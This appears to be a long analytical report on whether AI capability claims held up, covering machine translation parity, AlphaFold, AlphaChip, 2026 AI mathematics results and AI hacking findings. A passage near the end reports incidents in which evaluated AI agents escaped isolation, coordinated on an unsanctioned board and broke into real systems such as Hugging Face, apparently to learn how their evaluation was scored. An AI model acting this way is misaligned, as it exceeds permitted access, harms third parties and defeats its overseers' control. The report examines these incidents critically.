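*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found another problem with the test set, which was that about half of its 2,001 "Chinese" sentences had started out as English news. Translators had put them into Chinese for the test, and Microsoft's system was turning them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so these sentences were probably easier for the machine. On a scale where higher is better, the human translations scored 1.94 and the machine's 1.20 for text originally in Chinese. For text originally in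 English, the machine scored slightly higher (1.06 to 0.77), but the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings that Microsoft had collected and found that the human translations were significantly better for sentences originally in Chinese. A strict rater could give the 2018 claim a comparison gap of 1 as well, because the professionals scored higher in data Microsoft already had, on the half of the test that best matched the claim.

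Expertise also seemed to make a difference. In Toral and colleagues' study, the two professional translators rated the human translations 1.05 points above the machine's, while the three bilingual researchers rated them only 0.38 above. The professionals also agreed with each other slightly more (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13). The groups were so small that these differences are suggestive at best.

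The two groups later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which attributed the parity finding to weaknesses in the evaluation but noted that Microsoft had followed best practice at the time. The field's standard test, which Microsoft used, was no longer sensitive enough for systems this good.

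Newer translation systems have done well on better tests. The field's main annual competition, WMT, now uses documents in their original language and professional annotators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations made the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs that year. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the three pairs for which WMT's annotators had marked every error in 2024, and found that the best system outscored the human translation in all three.

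None of those results is for Chinese to English. WMT tested that pair in 2023, and the human translation came 12th out of 16, but annotators found errors in 87% of its segments. Beating such a poor translation doesn't show that a system matches a good professional. Given the results for other languages, today's best systems probably do match professionals on ordinary Chinese news, but these tests don't prove it.

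Systems that match human translators on ordinary text can still make obvious mistakes. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 examples that contributors had written to defeat leading models. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for which the models shown used a feminine Czech word for "nurses". The best model passed about 40% of the examples in the evaluation set. That figure doesn't measure everyday performance, because contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. Even on these examples, bilingual annotators at first scored the human translations only slightly higher than the best model's, at 81 and 77 out of 100. After they were told which errors to look for, the scores were 91 and 68.

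### Speech, reading and X-rays

Three other claims in the table also rely on comparing AI with people, and in each case the group of people or the test was narrower than the announcement suggested.

Microsoft's speech system matched professional transcribers' 5.9% error rate on a standard set of recorded phone calls. A few months later, IBM researchers measured a 5.1% error rate among transcribers who worked more carefully. On a harder set of calls between friends and family, Microsoft had measured a human error rate of 11.3%. IBM's transcribers had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with 10.3% for IBM's own software.

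SQuAD is a reading benchmark in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly passed the human score for exact answers. On the benchmark's other measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers, people still led by about 91 to 89. Jia and Liang had already shown in 2017 that adding one distracting sentence to each passage cut the average score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%.

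The radiologists compared with CheXNet, a Stanford system, had to judge single X-rays without the patient's history, which doctors normally use to diagnose pneumonia. In 2018 Zech and colleagues tested similar networks on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and the networks did significantly worse in three of five comparisons.

### AlphaFold 2: predicting what nobody had published

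A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested whether computers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone.

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out or will soon work out, but have not yet published. Competing teams receive only the sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which prediction. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids close to their true positions. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory methods.

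At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2, from Google's sister company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

The rules ruled out several of the ways in which other AI results have become inflated:

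- DeepMind could not have trained on the answers, because nobody had published them.
- It had no say in which proteins the organisers chose.
- Teams could submit up to five predictions per protein, but had to rank them in advance, and the main comparison used the one they ranked first. DeepMind couldn't pick its best result afterwards.
- Around a hundred other teams attempted the same proteins, so it was clear how hard they were.

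Further evidence came from a German laboratory that had spent about a decade failing to interpret its X-ray data on one of the proteins. It quickly worked out the structure using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide. That would have been very unlikely if the prediction had been badly wrong.

DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", and many news reports shortened this to "solved". CASP14 mainly tested predictions of the final shape of single protein chains. It didn't test whether the system could explain how a chain folds, which is part of what biologists mean by the protein-folding problem. Many proteins also switch between shapes, have flexible parts with no fixed shape, or work only when joined to other molecules. DeepMind acknowledged some of these limits in its announcement, including the open question of how proteins combine with each other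 and with DNA or drugs.

A rater could give the evidence a scope score of 1 and the claimed "solution" a 2. The central result has held up very well. DeepMind released the code in 2021, scientists around the world now use the predictions routinely, and two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A later version, AlphaFold 3, extended the approach to many combinations of proteins with other molecules.

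### Chip layout: a dispute without a common test

Computer chips contain large blocks, such as banks of memory, and engineers must decide where to place each one. A poor arrangement makes the chip slower, larger or more power-hungry. Google trained a system, later named AlphaChip, to place the blocks one at a time. It received a score for each complete layout, based on the length and congestion of the wiring and how tightly the parts were packed. Its developers reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics" in under six hours.

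Critics replied that older methods do better. Their main alternative is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help and sometimes accepts a harmful one to avoid getting stuck. Another team inside Google reported in 2022 that a well-tuned version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google did not publish that study. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply from Google's side, says an internal committee decided that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

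Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, working outside Google, rebuilt parts of the method that the company had not released. They too found that annealing and human engineers did better (*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). Goldie and colleagues objected that the first version of this work had not run the method as *Nature* described it, and Cheng and colleagues have since revised their tests in response.

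| Google's objection | Cheng and colleagues' revised tests |
|---|---|
| The system had no practice on other chips first | They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, and also trained their own |
| 26 processes collected training data, instead of 512 | They used 256, and cited Google's own statement that more would only save time |
| 8 graphics processors, instead of 16 | They kept 8, the number in Google's published instructions for reproducing a result |
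| Training stopped too early | They doubled its length, and repeated runs on larger circuits that failed to settle |
| The test chips used outdated manufacturing processes | They added circuits for a modern 7-nanometre process |

Simulated annealing and human designers still produced better layouts than AlphaChip, and used far less computing power. These results resolve most of Google's technical objections, at least for public test circuits.

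Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the system in its own AI chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of these chips, 15 in another and 25 in a third. They also describe a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google probably wouldn't put bad layouts into chips that cost it billions, but a layout can be good enough to manufacture without being better than the best alternative. Outsiders can't check whether AlphaChip's layouts are better because the designs are secret, and the licences for commercial tools generally forbid publishing comparisons.

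*Nature* reviewed the paper again after the criticism. It attached a warning note in September 2023, then removed it a year later and published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal as finding "little that actually needs correcting". Cheng and colleagues say that neither the data nor the code was fully available, still, in November 2025.

Both sides have interests to defend. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip. They point out that Igor Markov, a prominent critic, worked for a company that sells competing software, and that Andrew Kahng, a senior author of the replication, helped create one of the methods they claimed AlphaChip beat.

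People disagree about AlphaChip partly because they are judging different claims. It very likely produces good layouts for Google's chips when it has Google's data and computing power. The public evidence is against the broader claim that it beats well-tuned older methods on chips in general.

### Inflated, then true of something else

Other systems later did what several of the inflated claims described, after very different delays. Useful machine translation took decades, and the methods that achieved it had almost nothing in common with Georgetown's tags.

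Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges. The organisers counted this as a pass because Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool people 30% of the time after five minutes. Turing had not proposed 30% as a pass mark. Jones and Bergen published a far stronger result in 2025. In their experiment, people spent five minutes talking to both a program and another person, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character, over the real person 73% of the time.

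Other delays were short. Microsoft's next speech system matched IBM's stricter estimate of the human error rate, 5.1%, on the original set of phone calls in August 2017, ten months after the first announcement. BERT passed the human scores on both SQuAD measures in October 2018, nine months after the headlines about reading. The evidence didn't support either claim when it was made, but anyone who dismissed them as hype would have badly misjudged how soon machines would reach those milestones.

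### What the claims that held had in common

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the quiz system Watson each won a public contest against opponents who badly wanted to win. Unlike a fixed set of questions, such opponents can look for a system's weaknesses. Lee Sedol found one in AlphaGo and won their fourth game. AlphaFold 2 had no such opponent, but its test was blind and its rivals had good reason to look for flaws.

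Contests are also limited as evidence because they are short. Deep Blue won two of its six games, lost one and drew three. Each of two equally good Go players has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, as AlphaGo did. The matches proved that the programs had won, which is all the table credits them with. Most of the evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than any human came later, when a newer version won 60 online games against top professionals and then beat Ke Jie, the world's highest-ranked player, 3–0.

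Whether a claim held up seems to have depended more on who controlled the difficulty of the test than on whether the test was public or blind. Kasparov and Lee chose their own moves and CASP's organisers chose the proteins, whereas Georgetown's linguists wrote the sentences that their program would translate. The Georgetown claim did not hold up even though reporters and officials watched the demonstration. Nor did the claims about Goostman, whose judges talked to it at a public event at the Royal Society in London, or Microsoft's translation system, whose raters did not know which translations came from a machine.

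Even a hard test supports only claims about what it tested. Watson beat strong opponents at Jeopardy! on questions that IBM had not chosen, but the win was almost no evidence that it could help treat cancer.

Chip design has no equivalent of CASP. Organisers of such a contest could give Google and its critics new, unpublished circuits and a deadline, let each side run its own software, and have a neutral team measure the layouts. Google would not have to reveal its own designs, and could no longer object that its critics had run its method incorrectly.

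## How well did the mathematics and hacking claims of 2026 hold up?

Many of AI developers' most striking claims of 2026 were about mathematics and hacking, and most of these have held up better than the older claims about translation and medicine. Outsiders can check whether a proof is correct or a software attack works without knowing much about the system that produced it.

### Points one unit apart

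In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully rescaled grid does better, with about

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Because log log n keeps growing, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

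In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement matters only for enormous n. If C were 0.5, for example, the grid's extra exponent would not fall below 0.014 until n had more than a quadrillion digits. The proof still refutes the conjecture, which was about growth without limit.

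Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. Algebraic number theorists knew the necessary tools well but did not expect them to help with a question about points on a plane.

OpenAI had good evidence for its strong claim that AI had, for the first time, autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield. Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement and wrote a companion paper. Seven months earlier, one of them, Bloom, had publicly corrected OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous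 AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). OpenAI chose who saw the proof early, but it also published it, so anyone could look for errors.

The announcement and the evidence both score 3 for novelty and 2 for autonomy, since people set the problem and checked the answer. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced this success. Selecting results this way can inflate a leaderboard score, as on LMArena, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Readers would still need the number of failures to judge how often the model succeeds.

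### What the Navier-Stokes proof establishes

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition on the right means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blowup).

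The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth in unlimited space, and statement B is the same claim for a repeating box. Statements C and D are that some flow breaks down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D, the statements in the official problem description that smooth solutions can break down. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and spins ever faster as it stretches and narrows, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

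The difficulty lies in the word "smooth". Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and then rearrange the equation to find the force it would need:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Normally that force would blow up too, so the infinity would have been built into the problem. In OpenAI's solution, the individual terms on the right side of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that their sum is smooth.

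The proof is correct. OpenAI released it with a formal version in Lean, which GPT-6 Astra had produced in 17 hours.

OpenAI's claim to have resolved the prize problem was not inflated, because statement C is one of the four official statements. But C does not contradict statement A, which concerns a fluid with no outside force, so the September proof left open whether a fluid can blow up on its own. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, posted a proof that it can. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that this result is stronger than OpenAI's. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also proved a blowup without outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized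 Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the Euler result first because mathematicians understood it best. It has both a human-readable proof and a Lean version.

OpenAI first announced its Navier-Stokes result on a press call, before outsiders had seen the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published documents narrowed the claim in ways the call had not. OpenAI also said in the documents that it did not intend to claim the prize.

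OpenAI's announcement described how much its staff had steered the system. They gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. About 100 agents found an Euler blowup without outside force in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier-Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the work began, at a cost that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put at several million dollars. A rater could score this as 1 or 2 for autonomy, but the gap is 0 either way because OpenAI disclosed the steering.

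### Who had the ideas?

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had released their own proofs, made with a lot of help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They showed that a smooth force can produce a blowup in the Euler equations and two related systems.

Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Tao (2026) explains that the method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then a finer ripple is added. Earlier versions needed a rough force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's proof also drew heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who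 wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

Buckmaster questioned how OpenAI had arrived at its approach. He and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's Codex in their research, and OpenAI started work only after hearing rumours about a result like theirs. Kahn describes the pair's solution to one part of the prize problem as almost identical to OpenAI's. Buckmaster did not claim to know whether OpenAI had used their data.

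OpenAI denied the allegations. Its account is that:

- a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems prompted the effort on 1 September, and the company realised only later whose work the rumour concerned;
- neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem;
- it is unlikely, but the company can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models;
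- the proofs differ substantially, and OpenAI's Euler result needs no outside force, whereas theirs did.

OpenAI also recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

OpenAI's account is plausible. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the agents didn't need private drafts to find it. A proof for the unforced Euler equations also can't simply have been copied from one that depends on a force. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to take OpenAI's word for what it contains, which is the most important part of the account. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Axios raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

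This could affect the autonomy score, because ideas taken from someone's private drafts would count as human help. It doesn't affect the mathematics, which Lean has checked. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it refused to count one solution after an author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

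### 722 manuscripts and three withdrawals

On 6 October OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. The company's own page, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is restrained. It describes "a broad range of new mathematical results", says many have Lean proofs, and estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). It contained 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs existed for 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

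One of those proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24 that is about 10^21, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10^12. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

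The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is a minimum for the share of manuscripts with serious errors. It counts only the errors that someone found and OpenAI acknowledged within a day, and the zeta paper alone is 199 pages long. The rate that people observe is the true rate multiplied by the chance that they have found each error:

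observed rate = true rate × share of errors found

The true rate of serious errors would be 0.4% if readers had found all of them, and about 4% if they had found one in ten. The 0.4% is a minimum because it counts only confirmed errors, and it could rise as people read more.

The average is also probably too low for manuscripts without Lean proofs. A proof that has passed Lean can't contain a sign error that breaks the argument, so the remaining errors should be in the other manuscripts. If 42% of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, about 419 did not, and three of those is 0.7%. An error in one paper can also undermine others that rely on it. For example, the model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch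 that he expected people to find more errors.

The three withdrawn manuscripts count as failed proofs, but the results they described are unresolved, because someone may repair the arguments. The sensible verdict on the release as a whole is that the Lean-checked results held and most of the others remain unresolved. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

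### Starting from the problems

The number of manuscripts OpenAI has published is a poor guide to how many important problems AI has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

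| Starting list | Problems resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 problems that papers mention most (djbinder) | 32 in six months | 32% |
| 500 problems that AI systems ranked as most important (Leech and colleagues) | 90 in the October release | 18% |
| About 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model (Leech and colleagues) | 372, of which about 234 fully | 9%, or 6% fully |

The shares aren't directly comparable because the top row covers every developer and six months of work, while the others cover one release by one company. Developers probably also use more computing power on problems that will make news.

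Pagel counted solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with stated AI use, and 13 claimed in 2026, all with AI. Her total is lower than djbinder's, but both counts show a sudden rise.

Both counts avoid a weakness of collecting controversies, because a problem isn't listed just because someone posted something embarrassing about it. But they measure what AI has achieved, not how often developers exaggerate. A company could announce ten false proofs for each true one without changing either count.

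The counts also suggest that AI does not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372, or 21%.

### Mythos and the flaws it found

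In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at hacking for general release. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also claimed that AI could now outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws.

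Anthropic could describe only a few of the flaws, because most had not yet been fixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. Readers therefore could not verify the total.

Outside checks supported much of the claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

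Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. It reported that an elite human researcher could have found any of them. The fixes are strong evidence that the model can find real flaws, because Mozilla had the code and no reason to fix imaginary problems.

The security company AISLE raised a different objection after giving small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Many of the models spotted the problem, which suggests that Mythos's advantage at recognising a flaw was smaller than the announcement implied. But AISLE had already done part of the work by choosing the relevant code from a very large program, and it sells a competing service.

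Raters could give Anthropic's comparison with people a 3, because it claims the model surpasses most experts, and the evidence a 2, which makes the comparison gap 1. The model found some flaws that experts had missed for decades, which suggests at least expert ability. But nobody had given experts and the model the same code and the same amount of time, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model surpasses most experts.

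### HAWK: a test with real opponents

A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its report on the attack, credits Mythos Preview and one researcher, and puts the effort at 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure strength as an exponent, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

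HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They were the people best able to find a mistake in the attack and had the most reason to look for one, but they accepted it. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk, and Anthropic's claim was limited to a candidate standard.

Here is how the main claims score together.

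| Claim | Evidence on the day | Largest gap | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview outdoes all but the best people at finding and exploiting flaws, April | Many real flaws, few of them public, and no matched human test | Comparison 1 | Held in a narrower form (April 2026) |
| AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, May | Public proof, checked by outside mathematicians | 0 | Held (May 2026) |
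| AI weakened HAWK, July | Published attack | 0 | Held (July 2026) |
| AI resolved the Navier-Stokes prize problem, September | Public proof with Lean files | 0 | Held (September 2026) |
| AI produced new results on hundreds of open problems, October | 722 manuscripts, with Lean proofs for under half of the results | 0 | Three manuscripts failed, Lean-checked results held, most others unresolved (October 2026) |

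Like the earlier tables, this one covers only famous claims.

### Gebru and Bender's objection

On 22 September Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, published a much harsher assessment. Gebru and Bender, in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, argued that:

- the mathematical results were less novel than they appeared;
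- the break-ins by AI systems were essentially failures of security at the companies involved;
- talk of models "going rogue" makes a product carry responsibility that belongs to its maker.

They wrote two weeks after the Navier-Stokes proof and before the October manuscripts, so it would be unfair to judge them by later results. The earlier proofs are enough to test their claims about novelty.

They have a point about methods, but the theorems were still new. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof owed a great deal to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the unit distance proof used established number theory. In October, the mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used one of his favourite tricks. Mathematicians regularly build on each other's methods, though, and a theorem is new if nobody has proved it before. Nobody had settled the unit distance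 conjecture in 80 years, or any of the four Navier-Stokes statements since Clay set the prize in 2000. Under the scheme these results score 3 for novelty, so a critic who rated them as minor would understate AI's capability by at least one point.

The results could also be real without being useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. OpenAI's pages did not inflate the results' readiness by advertising them as improvements to engineering. However, its unit distance announcement suggested that the model's reasoning skills would carry over to fields such as biology and medicine, which the proof could not show.

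Gebru and Bender have a stronger case about the break-ins. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI was responsible for keeping the agents isolated.

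Anthropic's incidents support the same criticism. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the company told its models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models then broke into real systems.

But negligence explains only why the agents could get out, not what they did next. METR found that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and judged the behaviour misaligned. A weak system would not have broken in, however badly the test was secured. The incidents are therefore evidence of both poor safeguards and strong capabilities, and the "mere hype" reading fits METR's findings badly.

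Gebru and Bender's warning about language is sound. A company that says its model "went rogue" draws attention away from the people who configured the test. The phrase also makes the product sound powerful, which may suit the company. But an accurate description must include both the company's mistakes and the agents' actions, because a regulator who looked only at the mistakes would underestimate what the next misconfiguration could cause.

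### What checking can and can't do

Claims about proofs are more trustworthy than claims about open-ended work, largely because proofs can be checked much more reliably. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and produces convincing but wrong proofs for the other 3,700. A reviewer who accepts 1% of the wrong proofs would let 37 through, so 37 of the 337 published results (11%) would be wrong. The more attempts a company makes, the more a small weakness in the checking matters. Checking proofs in Lean nearly eliminates that weakness, though someone may still formalise the wrong statement.

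The problem's wording also limits exaggeration. Other people wrote the Navier-Stokes statements 26 years ago, so OpenAI couldn't adjust them to suit its result. By contrast, Microsoft's researchers had to define "human parity" in translation themselves, and there is no agreed definition of AGI.

Checking a proof doesn't mean anyone understands it, however. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof has 17 million lines, and Pagel notes that no human has read them. Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. The claim that AI proved the hypothesis is sound, but it would be unsound to claim that AI has explained why the hypothesis is true, at least until someone extracts the ideas from the proof.

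Hacking claims are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than open-ended work. Mozilla could test each reported flaw against its own code, and HAWK's designers could follow the attack step by step. But how dangerous a model is also depends on factors such as how quickly companies install fixes, whether anyone is watching the network and how skilled the attacker already is. No single test covers all of these, so the evidence that Mythos found a given flaw was much better than the evidence that it could defeat a well-defended company.

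## How often are AI capabilities overstated or understated, and by whom?

No published study appears to show how often AI developers inflate their announcements. Critics have mostly used examples they picked, as Chan did, rather than a complete list like the Cardiff team's. No one seems to have measured the rate for universities' or governments' AI announcements either.

Researchers have measured related things, such as the wording of medical papers, companies' statements to investors, and the age of the models that academics test. Most of these studies are about overstatement, but one of the largest is mainly relevant to understatement.

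### Developers' launch posts

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) comes closest to a complete sample. It lists every benchmark that 11 major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

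This makes it hard to compare models from launch posts, and it lets developers choose flattering benchmarks. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and luck decides which comes first on each. Each model will lead on about ten. If each developer publishes only its own wins, each post will show its model beating the other on every benchmark listed, and all the numbers will be correct. Baack and colleagues can't tell how often this happens, because they recorded only the benchmarks that developers mentioned and couldn't see any omitted results.

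Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of announcements featuring it presented it as a coding benchmark. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who sees a programming score under "reasoning" may infer a broader ability than the test measured, which would be a scope gap of 1. But a label in a table is a weak claim, and raters might reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

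Developers created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and more than half of them came out in 2025. A company may build a benchmark because no good one exists, but it still chooses the questions. The older milestone claims held up best when someone other than the developer controlled the difficulty.

Baack and colleagues' percentages show how freely developers choose what to report. This freedom makes exaggeration possible, but the study did not measure exaggeration because it did not compare any claim with its evidence.

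### Flawed tests

An accurate score can still mislead if the test doesn't measure the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues (2025), led by the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They concluded that the usual testing methods routinely overstate AI performance and lack scientific rigour, according to OODA Loop's *AI’s capabilities may be exaggerated by flawed tests, according to new study*. They reviewed the tests' design, so their work doesn't show how many announcements quote a misleading score.

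Benchmark flaws can also make a model look worse than it is. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. If all those official answers were wrong, a model that got every question right would score 71% on that part of the exam. Baack and colleagues found that developers kept citing the exam, with more than 60% of its appearances in 2025 launch announcements coming after FutureHouse published its review.

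### Medical papers before language models

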